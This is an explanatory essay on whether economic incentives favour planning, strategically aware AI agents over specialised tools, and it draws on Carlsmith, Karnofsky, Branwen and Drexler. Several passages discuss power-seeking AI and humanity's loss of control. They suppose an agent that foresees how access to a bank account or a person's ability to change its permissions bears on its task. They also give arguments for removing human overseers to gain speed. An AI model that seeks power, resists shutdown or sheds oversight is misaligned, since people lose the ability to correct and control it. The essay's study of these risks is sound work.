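# Would an automated economy favour AI agents that plan, or specialised tools?

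## Tools, workflows and agents that plan

Companies that use artificial intelligence to automate work differ in how much they leave to it. An insurer can buy a program that drafts replies to customers for an employee to read and send. A bank can run every loan application through the same series of AI checks, in an order its staff have set. A software firm can give an AI system a description of a fault, let it work on the code, and look at the repair some hours later. All three products could use the same large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and then follows written instructions.

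As automation spreads, those choices will add up, and AI developers will have a strong incentive to build more of whatever attracts most of the money. That could be bounded products like the insurer's, or systems that pursue a goal over days or months with a broad understanding of the world they work in. The incentives depend on costs, customers and technology, and may differ between kinds of work, but the people who first debated them did so because they were worried about the safety of advanced AI.

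### The tool proposal

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of very capable AI. One of his complaints was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The driver can take that route, change the settings and ask again, or ignore it.

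Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises that calculation for the user, including what the action would lead to and which alternatives also scored well, while an agent carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either one. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's or broader. His evidence was the software of the day. Even IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could just as easily have listed its top answers with their scores.

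That evidence came from programs whose steps people had written by hand. Karnofsky admitted that he was not highly confident that intelligence in general can be separated into parts so neatly. He also reported an objection that has stayed relevant longer than much of the exchange, which is that people would build agents anyway to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He did not deny that some would, but he thought the remedy was security against reckless builders.

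Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle" (an oracle is an AI that only answers questions). The new name drew attention to the planning, since a program that works out the best action has done much of what an agent does. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen took the map example and pointed out that drivers want good directions only as a way to reach their destination, preferably without driving.

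Many systems are neither tools nor agents, because they act without choosing what to do. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes these systems, which it calls workflows, from agents. In a workflow, people fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model does its part at each one. In an agent, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, until the job is finished or it reaches a limit such as a maximum number of rounds. A coding agent works this way because the number of files it must change depends on the fault, so nobody can write down the steps in advance.

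### One clinic, three systems

US health insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment unless the clinic gets their approval first, and preparing the request takes skilled staff a lot of time. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run AI systems for real users, one of which had automated this paperwork. A clinic could automate the work to different degrees.

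The most modest choice is a drafting tool. A clerk opens the patient's file, asks the model to draft a request to the insurer, then corrects the draft and decides whether to send it.

The team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had gone further and built a workflow. Their system looks up what the patient's insurance covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model completes each step without help, but the goal and the order of the steps are fixed. Another model scores how confident it is in each result, and experts review the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest. Pan and colleagues call this system an agent, as much of the industry would, but by Anthropic's distinction it is a workflow. The number of firms counted as having "adopted agents" therefore depends on which definition is used.

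In an invented version of this case, the clinic's owner connects a capable general model to the billing software, the appointment calendar and the email account, and tells it to raise the clinic's income over the coming year, without listing any steps. The agent might appeal against refused requests, fill cancelled appointments, chase unpaid bills, or work out which insurers pay late and suggest dropping them. Choosing among these requires some idea of how insurers, patients and staff will react. The agent will also wait a long time to find out whether it chose well. Even for the narrow approvals job, Pan and colleagues found that feedback came only through real consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

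The income agent differs from the approvals workflow in that the model chooses the steps and the goal is far wider. A clinic could let the model choose the steps while keeping the goal narrow. It could give an agent the single task of getting one patient's treatment approved, and let it search the records, query the insurer and resubmit as it saw fit. The agent could work this way for hours without touching the clinic's wider affairs.

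### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a careful account of what sets the income agent apart in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In his sense, a system engages in agentic planning if it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to select actions whose outcomes score well by some criteria.

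He asks only that a system fit this description closely enough for the description to predict its behaviour. The system need not contain an explicit formula for its goal, maximise anything, plan all the time, or have long-term aims. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, qualifies, as do various self-driving cars, as far as he understood them, but thermostats and forest fires do not. He left some cases open, among them AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and GPT-3, an early language model. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself count as planning in this sense, because a language model must use plans to select its own outputs in pursuit of an objective.

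Karnofsky looked at what happens after the calculation, while Carlsmith looks at how the system arrives at its output, and he says explicitly that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent. An AI research assistant that only writes answers for a human reader, but plans which documents to read and which leads to drop, is a tool by Karnofsky's test and an agentic planner by Carlsmith's. A firm that buys only tools in Karnofsky's sense may therefore still be buying systems that plan.

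A planner also has strategic awareness if the model behind its plans is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could answer, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it would use that knowledge in its planning. Systems can have strategic awareness to different degrees.

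AlphaGo plans superbly but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars lacked it too. As he understood them in 2021, they combined long-range route planning, based on a rather thin model of the world, with short-range predictions of what others on the road would do, and neither part seemed broad enough to cover questions about power. He added that he had not investigated this, so his view is an informed impression of the cars of that time.

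The question hardly applies to the clinic's approvals workflow, but it does apply to the income agent. If that agent could foresee what access to the clinic's bank account would allow, or how the practice manager might change its permissions, that knowledge would be directly relevant to its task, even if nobody intended any harm.

Carlsmith adds a third condition, advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. He calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system may consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans by itself. The clinic's income agent could easily lack advanced capability, just as a mediocre office manager can plan and understand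 who has power in the office without outperforming anyone.

### Three properties that vary separately

Acting autonomously, working for a long time and handling any kind of task are separate properties, though people who talk about "agents" often have all three in mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of four properties: autonomy, the complexity of the goals they can handle, generality (the range of tasks they cover) and efficacy (roughly, how much they can change in their surroundings).

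Two researchers rated four AI systems, and Waymo's driverless car got the highest score for autonomy, a 4, but only a 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot model of 2022, got a 3 for generality and the lowest autonomy score, a 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with software tools, matched the car on goal complexity and ChatGPT-3.5 on generality. AlphaGo matched Claude on autonomy, with a 3, but had the lowest generality score. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and the language models are long out of date, but small errors in the scores would not change the finding that these properties have no fixed relation to one another.

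Horizon, the length of the job, is close to what they mean by goal complexity. They suggest plan length as a stand-in for goal complexity, judged against the effort a human would need. The evaluation group METR measures software work in this way, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a task the leading models can complete. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which gave it tighter estimates for the most capable models.

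Four familiar systems show how the properties mix. The placements are approximate.

| System | Acts by itself? | Horizon | Specialised? | Agentic planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | No, a person uses the text | Short: one passage at a time | Yes, if built only to translate | Does not seem to need it |
| Route planner | No, the driver decides | Short: one request | Yes | Produces a plan but does not carry it out |
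| Driverless taxi | Yes, with occasional remote help | One ride | Yes | Yes, within driving |
| Coding agent | Yes, usually until a person reviews the result | Minutes to many hours | Partly: a general model set up for software | Yes |

Some of these entries are hard to classify. A novel takes a human translator months, so the translation model has a very long horizon in human time, but its horizon in steps is short because it can work passage by passage with little need to look ahead. The route planner's plan may cover two days of driving, yet the program finishes its own work when it displays the route. The taxi is the most useful case for an argument about incentives, because it acts in traffic with nobody at the wheel but does only one kind of job. A company that pays for driverless taxis has shown that it values autonomy, but not whether it would pay for a system that also runs the fleet's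 finances.

### What "incentive" means here

In ordinary speech, there is an incentive to build something when somebody wants it enough to pay for it. Carlsmith uses the word more broadly. If people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make them uses flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for a fire-resistant one.

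If the clinic's owner wants only drafted letters, the cheapest source of good ones may be a general model that has also acquired, through training, some ability to plan and a broad picture of how insurers, offices and computers work. The owner's money then helps pay for systems that plan, though nobody at the clinic asked for planning. So Carlsmith's incentives include demand for planning itself, the pressure to use whichever training methods are cheapest, and properties that emerge unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated.

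Developers could have strong incentives to build planning models even if clinics bought only drafting tools, because those tools could run on planning models. This makes the claim about incentives easier to satisfy than it sounds, and harder to test against sales figures. But if someone found a cheap way to leave planning out, the incentive would disappear without any change in what customers want, so it depends on that cost as much as on demand for planning.

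The claim bears on the second of six premises in Carlsmith's argument about the world by 2070. The premises are that (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would; (4) some of these power-seeking systems are deployed, seek power and do great damage; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Each premise assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith gave the second premise a probability of 80%. Combined with his figures for the other five, this put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5%, an overall estimate that he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

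The remaining 20% covers futures in which other kinds of system are "basically the only game in town". Even in the other 80%, he expected systems without planning and strategic awareness to play a key part in the economy, so he was not forecasting that planners would crowd out tools. He did not say how strong an incentive has to be to count as strong, and he called his numbers unstable and the premises too imprecise for real forecasting. When he rewrote the argument without a step about incentives, he cut his probability for the next premise, about how much harder safe systems are to build, from 40% to 35%. He reasoned that without strong incentives, fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

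## The argument that buyers will favour agents that plan

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build APS systems: usefulness, efficient training and unintended by-products. He puts the most weight on usefulness, and writes that he would be substantially comforted if APS systems turned out to have no special advantage.

### Work that seems to need a plan

A firm launching a new product has to choose the price, design, advertising and timing together, in a market it has not faced before, and it cannot repeat the launch a thousand times to see which version sells. Carlsmith expects planning to help most in settings like this, which are complex and new and leave little room for trial and error. A system with a good model of how actions lead to outcomes can compare possible launches without trying them. Scientific experiments and military campaigns have the same structure,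 as do many of the smaller tasks within them, such as gathering information, dealing with the people involved and dividing up a budget. Planning matters less for choosing between two advert headlines, because a firm can show each one to a million readers online and keep the one that does better without knowing why.

Most of these projects also involve customers, rivals and officials, who react. A system does better if it understands its situation and its options, so organisations that want help with business, military or political strategy have a reason to buy this strategic awareness as well as the ability to plan. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it plans its own research.

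Carlsmith distrusts the simple version of this argument, which assumes that an AI will need the same abilities humans use to do a task. Evolution shaped human minds under constraints that AI developers do not face, and he thinks the record of such claims is quite poor. One might have expected StarCraft or complex code to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that handled them planned at all. Similarly, squirrels bury nuts for the winter, but this is weak evidence that they plan.

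The code example looks less one-sided now than in 2021. A model can write a short function in one pass with no sign of a plan, but coding agents that run for hours have to choose their own steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that longer tasks generally require more initiative from the AI. That seems right about choosing steps. It is much less clear that longer tasks require strategic awareness, since an agent can fix a bug in a billing program without knowing who has power in the company that owns it.

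Specialised systems can also be combined into one that plans. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term strategy with four programs. One generates plans, another predicts what each plan would do to long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits it into tasks for further systems. No single program pursues higher earnings, but the combination does, so a company that bought only specialised systems could still end up with a planner. The engineer Eric Drexler, who expects bounded AI services to do the work of general agents, would answer that the chief executive can take such a system's advice and still make the decision.

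### Cheap training, and planning nobody asked for

Even a task that needs no plan may be cheapest to automate with a system that can plan. Many useful tasks, perhaps most, come with little data to learn from. Developers could build a system that learns new tasks from very few examples, instead of automating each task separately. Carlsmith can imagine that the best way to get such a system is to train planners with a broad picture of how the world works, then give them a little further training for each job. One method he mentions is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

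*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a related point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that the tasks in a modern economy are too numerous and varied for anyone to write special software for all of them, and that some would change before the programmers finished. This is a strong argument for generality but a weaker one for planning, because a general model can learn new tasks quickly and still hand every answer to a person instead of acting on it.

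Developers mostly built general models another way, by training them to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Carlsmith noted that this method makes it hard to limit what a system understands about its own situation. A model trained on millions of pages about companies, laws and computer networks has much of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, whether or not customers wanted it to. By his definition, though, it becomes strategically aware only if it uses that knowledge in its plans.

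His remaining reason is that planning could appear as a by-product. Heavy optimisation for something that does not look like planning, such as predicting text, might produce internal computation that makes and carries out plans, and the designers might not expect this or be able to tell. Separate modules might also interact in ways that amount to an agent nobody designed. Carlsmith thinks planning is more likely to appear this way if it is useful, because heavy optimisation should keep finding whatever kinds of thinking work well. His three reasons therefore tend to be right or wrong together, and the by-product argument in particular depends on what researchers find inside real models.

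### What a person in the loop costs

A human could do one of the jobs in the automated strategy office, such as judging whether each plan is legal. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check, but that efficiency may push people out as the other parts get faster. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, measures that pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does.

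Suppose that a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and that AI makes the rest of the job *s* times faster. The human part still takes *h*, while the rest shrinks to (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The speed-up never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs compete to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision, *h* = 0.5, and a firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now. If the overseer causes a tenth of the delay, the limit is ten times as fast.

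| Human share of the time | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| None | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |

The faster the AI gets, the more a human overseer slows the firm down. If the AI in the firm with the 50% overseer could do the overseer's part as fast as its own, removing the overseer would make trading 1.5 times faster with an AI that had doubled its speed, and about 50 times faster with one that had become a hundred times as fast. Branwen concludes that firms may well replace people with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

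Branwen's best illustration is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans, who no longer had to be grandmasters, mainly picked among moves that the program suggested. Branwen says that from around 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and that the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing opening moves. Chess fits this pattern unusually well because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself without limit, so a person who checks medical requests may stay useful for longer.

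Amdahl's law concerns the time one job takes, which is decisive in trading but matters little to a clinic that waits days for an insurer's answer. But the same formula works for staff time. If a clerk spends 30 minutes on each request, three of them on checking, instant drafting lets the clerk handle at most ten times as many requests. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes this argument using the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

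But a firm can cut the human share of the work without buying an agent, as the approvals workflow does by sending its experts only some of the cases. Amdahl's law is a reason to take people out of the process, but it favours agents that plan only where people were deciding what to do next. How small the human share can get depends on the cost of checking the work, which varies a great deal between tasks.

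YouTube is better evidence of demand for looking ahead, because its recommendations ran without human approval both before and after the change that Branwen describes. YouTube switched from predicting which video a user would watch next to a system trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of how each recommendation affected what the user did later. The work's lead author said in a 2019 talk that it brought the largest improvement from any single launch in two years. YouTube therefore gained a lot from attention to later consequences, though not necessarily from planning in Carlsmith's sense. Reinforcement learning can teach a system which choices tend to lead to better results later without teaching it to work out why.

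### The proof that an agent can always match a tool

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. A tool can only give answers, while an agent can give the same answers and also act. The best choice from a larger set of options is never worse than the best choice from a smaller set inside it. The agent can therefore match the tool by not acting, and can do better when acting would help.

Branwen's argument requires the agent to have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for its experiments to be useful. For the argument to hold for a buyer, agency must also cost nothing to add, run or supervise. He accepts elsewhere in the essay that it does have a cost, since agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. His economic conclusion is that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

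Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent which submits its own requests saves the clinic $8 of a clerk's time per request compared with a drafting tool, and costs $4 more to run and monitor. One in 200 of the agent's requests contains a serious mistake that costs $1,000, an average of $5 per request. The clinic then loses $1 per request by choosing the agent. If the error rate halves, the average cost of mistakes falls to $2.50 and the clinic gains $1.50 per request. The agent has every option the tool has in both cases, so the proof cannot show which one the clinic should buy.

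*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) makes a similar argument with a model of the whole economy. In the model's firms, less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass hard problems up to experts. The paper then adds either an autonomous AI, which can do routine work and give advice, or a "co-pilot", which can only advise. Total output is higher with the autonomous AI, which is unsurprising because the co-pilot is the same AI with one of its two roles removed. The model also assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, which makes people the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. It therefore shows how the gains would spread if agents worked well, but it is weak evidence that they do.

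The most knowledgeable people benefit most from autonomous AI, which takes over routine work and lets them apply their expertise more widely, while the least knowledgeable benefit most from co-pilots, which help them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The people with a say in what a firm buys will therefore not all want the same kind of AI.

Buyers may also want only a moderate amount of agency. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a scale that runs from a thermostat to a system that would buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Some systems in between push towards a goal in ordinary circumstances but never look for strange new ways to reach it. She thinks a huge number of fixed responses should be enough to build one that reliably tidies a house. Grace also observes that employers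 often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. She expects customers to pay for more agency only until the side effects outweigh the extra help. Rohin Shah, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, accepts that economic efficiency makes goal-directed systems the likely default, but thinks researchers could look for other designs that are just as efficient.

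Grace's point does not support the case for tools, since a rule-following house robot still acts by itself. But it does narrow what the market argument supports. Customers may pay for a system that gets a job done without searching widely for ways to do it, and the wide search is what makes strategic awareness relevant.

### Does acting make a system smarter?

Branwen thinks that tools will be less clever than agents, and regards this as more important than the economic argument. People who want safe AI might accept a slower tool if it were just as clever. A system that can choose actions can decide which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to work on a hard case, which examples to train on and what new data to ask for. Each of these choices helps it learn more efficiently.

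The simplest example is a system that must find the point between 0 and 1 where a label switches from "no" to "yes". If it learns from points picked at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples to locate the switch to within 0.001. If it picks the points itself, it can test the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the switch, and repeat, so ten examples are enough. In general, for an allowed error of ε, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε with random points, but only to log(1/ε) with chosen points.

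Some skills may be impossible to learn without acting. Branwen points out that a set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the recordings would have no examples to learn from. AlphaGo became about as strong as a professional by learning from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Much of this happens before a customer sees the product. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, but it could still have been used to suggest moves to a human player, who would then choose. Branwen also counts very small choices as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of a sentence to focus on, and translation models make those all the time. His argument therefore supports Carlsmith's claim about cheap training better than it supports the claim that customers will want agents.

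The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, doubts even that much. He compares a language model to a forklift, which makes its driver stronger without having aims of its own. He estimated that developers had spent 99.9% of their computing power on training such models to predict the next piece of text, and the rest on the adjustments that turn a predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent. Training at that scale takes trillions of small corrections, and a developer cannot wait for an action and a reward before each one. He replied to Branwen that tools and agents will specialise more than compete. Large models that do not act will do the hard intellectual work, and agents built on top of them will have their own uses.

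Barak does not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits, or that people must always stay in the loop. A reader replied that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do so, but Barak had not denied either point.

His figure of 99.9% dates from 2023. Since late 2024, developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from the training it added afterwards. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, a data company that helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

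Barak was right, however, that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that it gives a model far less information than predicting text does for the same compute. The research group Epoch AI cautions in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the data on this are thin and that the methods have probably become more efficient. It adds that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not do before, however long it was allowed to think.

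So training by action now matters far more than Barak's picture implied, and Branwen deserves some credit for that. But this training improves a general model that a developer can sell as either a tool or an agent, so the agent's seller still has to compete on how much work the agent saves.

### When the tool recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool would, by answering honestly, undermine the practice of using it only as a tool. Suppose someone asks such a tool for the best realistic plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which is fast and skilled, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to let the AI pursue it directly. Even if the plan doesn't say so explicitly, it could have the same effect by arranging for people to consult the AI constantly and follow its advice.

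One reader objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would not create an agent, because an agent would not stop. Google Maps, for example, gives a route to the place the user asked about, not to somewhere else. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent.

Whether Armstrong's argument applies to a tool depends on which plans the tool can consider. A route planner chooses among roads, so it can never propose to drive the car. If a clinic's owner asks a general model for the cheapest way to handle insurance requests, the model can propose anything it knows about, including that it be given access to the billing system. It could do so without any hidden motive, and a human consultant might recommend the same thing. But the advice would be good only if letting the AI act were cheaper, so the argument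 gives no independent evidence on whether it is. It does suggest that owners of general tools will soon learn that they could let the AI act.

### From incentive to inevitability

Barnett and colleagues take the position furthest. They say that choosing between tools that assist people and agents that replace them is a "false choice", because agents will offer benefits that tools cannot. They think AI will assist people while its abilities are limited, but that in the long run full substitutes for human labour will be far more competitive and somebody will build them. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end their essay by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

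Much of the evidence for this argument is about technology in general. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, and British and German engineers developed the jet engine independently in the 1930s. Such cases suggest that if one company declines to build agents, another will, but they do not show that customers will prefer agents once they exist. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies come first.

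Their comparison of nuclear power with nuclear weapons is more useful. Societies could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams did nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. By this reasoning, how strongly buyers favour agents depends on how closely a person with good tools, or a well-designed workflow, can match an agent's results at the same cost. The gap is huge for cleaning a thousand rooms, but it may be small for drafting a thousand letters that a clerk can check at a glance.

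If buyers favour agents that plan, their preference should be clearest on long, unfamiliar jobs in which each step depends on the last, and slight on repetitive ones. Firms would probably keep taking people out of the process as models improve, even if quality fell somewhat. General models would probably displace specialised ones wherever training data are scarce, and developers would probably struggle to remove planning from a model without losing abilities that customers pay for. Spending in 2025 and 2026 should also have begun to move from assistants to systems that choose their own steps. If firms instead automate heavily with fixed workflows and stop there, Branwen will have been right about the cost of keeping people in the process, but the case for planning will be much weaker.

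## The argument that specialised AI services will be enough

Carlsmith argued that the incentives to build APS systems would be strong, but he first listed five reasons for doubt, drawing heavily on an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. The simplest is that many tasks, such as translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond to something, do not seem to need planning. He limits this claim to current levels of performance, since nobody knows how the best possible translator would work internally. But he allows that most of the work that brings power, such as research and engineering, might not need planning either.

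Specialisation also makes work more efficient, as it does among factory workers. Garfinkel points out that a phone's torch, camera and speakers are all worse than the best ones sold separately. Carlsmith replies that people still carry phones because one device is more convenient than several. He also warns against inferring too much from the value of human generalists, because farmers need broad skills, but a farm can be automated without a single robot that does everything a farmer does.

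The AI systems of 2021 offered some evidence that specialised services would be enough, because they either did not plan or knew little about the wider world. That partly reflected what developers were able to build, but it might also have been a sign of what the economy would find useful. This evidence is now much weaker, because developers have since built coding agents that choose their own steps, and firms use them.

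Garfinkel's other two reasons are that planners with strategic awareness may be dangerous, and that they may have properties that would make their own welfare matter morally. Either worry could push developers towards simpler systems. Carlsmith notes that some developers will ignore both worries, and a few such developers would be enough to supply the customers who don't share them.

### What customers pay for

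Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the most thorough case for doing without general agents. He argues that customers want a task done, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and judge the result by its quality, reliability and cost. He grants that curiosity and old ambitions will lead some people to build machines that have their own open-ended goals, but he thinks commercial and military competition are stronger forces and require only services.

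Drexler argues that no single service needs every skill, so a system that designs spacecraft can be useless at ancient Greek. But people will keep wanting new services, so the economy needs a general way of creating them. He argues that AI can do this work too, by gradually taking over the steps of working out what the customer wants, designing and training a system, testing it, releasing it and improving it with experience. An economy that has automated all these steps can produce a system for any job that comes up, even if no single system can do every job. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" and treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

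Drexler argues that AI tools can speed up AI research, which leads to better tools, without any system modifying itself. He separates the product from the process that makes it, as a car company separates its cars from its factory. This removes one popular reason for expecting agents, the older idea that the main goal was an AI that could repeatedly rewrite itself to become cleverer.

He also gives engineering reasons for building large systems out of parts. A firm that has tested a vision component in one product can reuse it in the next. It can separately test a component that predicts what people would object to before connecting it to anything that acts. Developers can ask several independent systems for designs and use others to look for faults, as engineers already do when they bring in outside reviewers or pay a team to attack their own product. Customers should value this even if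 they never think about AI safety, because it makes products more reliable. The reviewing systems must differ from one another, though, since copies of one model may share the same mistakes.

Drexler thinks that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded job, the less it will overreach, though people often worry about the opposite. If developers reward a system for finishing a task quickly with little computing power, any time or computing power it uses for other ends lowers its reward. A champion Go program does not need to know that it is playing a game, and pressure to make the program compact would tend to remove such knowledge.

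That seems right about effort but doubtful about knowledge. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wanted a translation system that knew history, chemistry and human motives, because it would translate better. He argued that it still would not be an agent, since it would only turn one piece of text into another. It would also lack strategic awareness unless it used its knowledge to make its own plans. So Drexler can drop the claim that specialised systems will be ignorant and still argue that they will stick to their jobs.

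### One lesson for a million machines

Drexler's economic argument is that machines can learn at lower cost than people because they can pool what they learn. People learn mostly one at a time, and training each new person costs about as much as training the last. By his figures, Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. It could collect driving experience from all of them, train its software in one place and send the improved version back to every car.

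*N* copies working together can gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time a single machine would need. If learning to cope with roadworks took ten million hours of driving (an invented figure), one car would need more than 1,100 years, while 100,000 cars would need 100 hours each. The training computation and human supervision needed per copy also fall as 1/*N*. A single car that needed advice in every new situation would exhaust its owner, but a fleet needs each piece of advice only once. If engineers fix each new error promptly, the chance that any particular car is the one to meet it is at most about 1/*N*.

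This is a good argument for central training, but it does not favour specialised systems as much as Drexler supposed. If *F* is the fixed cost of developing a model and *v* is the cost of running it for one customer, then

cost per customer = *F*/*N* + *v*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model built only for clinics costs $2 million to develop and serves 1,000 clinics, or $2,000 per clinic. A general model might cost $1 billion and serve ten million customers, or $100 per customer. The specialised model is cheaper only if it saves each clinic more than $1,900 in running costs. In general, a broader model lets its developer spread development costs over more customers, as long as what the model learns for one of them helps with the others.

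In 2019 Drexler doubted that pooling learning across different tasks would help much. He pointed out that AI systems struggled to carry skills over even between similar video games, and he asked what single objective could train one system in conversation, driving and AI research. Predicting text has since proved to be much of the answer, because it covers almost every job people write about. Drexler accepted in 2023 that general models pool learning even more broadly than a fleet of cars does.

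Pooling also does not favour tools over agents. The self-driving cars in his example are agents, and he presents the whole argument as a reason to expect good agents.

### Tactics and strategy

Drexler does not object to agents as such. In the 2018 talk, he said he was inclined to use the word for any system that seems directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world, and that many of the services people want fit this description. He expects developers to build and sell such agents for bounded tasks, with limits on time and resources. He sees "no compelling value" in an agent that modifies itself, pursues open-ended goals and combines every ability in a single system.

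Carlsmith observes that many of Drexler's arguments do not address the claim Carlsmith is making. An APS system does not have to modify itself or have unlimited ambitions. An agent told to raise a clinic's income over the next year has a deadline and a budget, but it could still plan with a good understanding of who holds power over the clinic. Drexler could be right that nobody needs a self-improving agent even if Carlsmith is right that customers will pay for strategic planners.

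Drexler replies to that possibility by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. Speed matters in tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or placing a trade, and he agrees with Gwern Branwen that competition will lead people to leave these to machines. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people may not have settled the criteria for making them. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead suggest excellent options, and that a person could choose among them and lose very little.

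Drexler tests this argument on war, which he chose for the talk because it seemed a hard case. A commander might want AI to carry out manoeuvres at machine speed, but could also ask it for several plans that balance damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and foreign opinion differently, and pick one. There is time to do this even for a strategy that calls for an instant response. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, though the strategy provides for immediate retaliation. In a rare emergency, a leader could glance at a list of good options and choose by instinct. Drexler also expects senior people to keep their authority because they like having it, even if giving it up would be more efficient.

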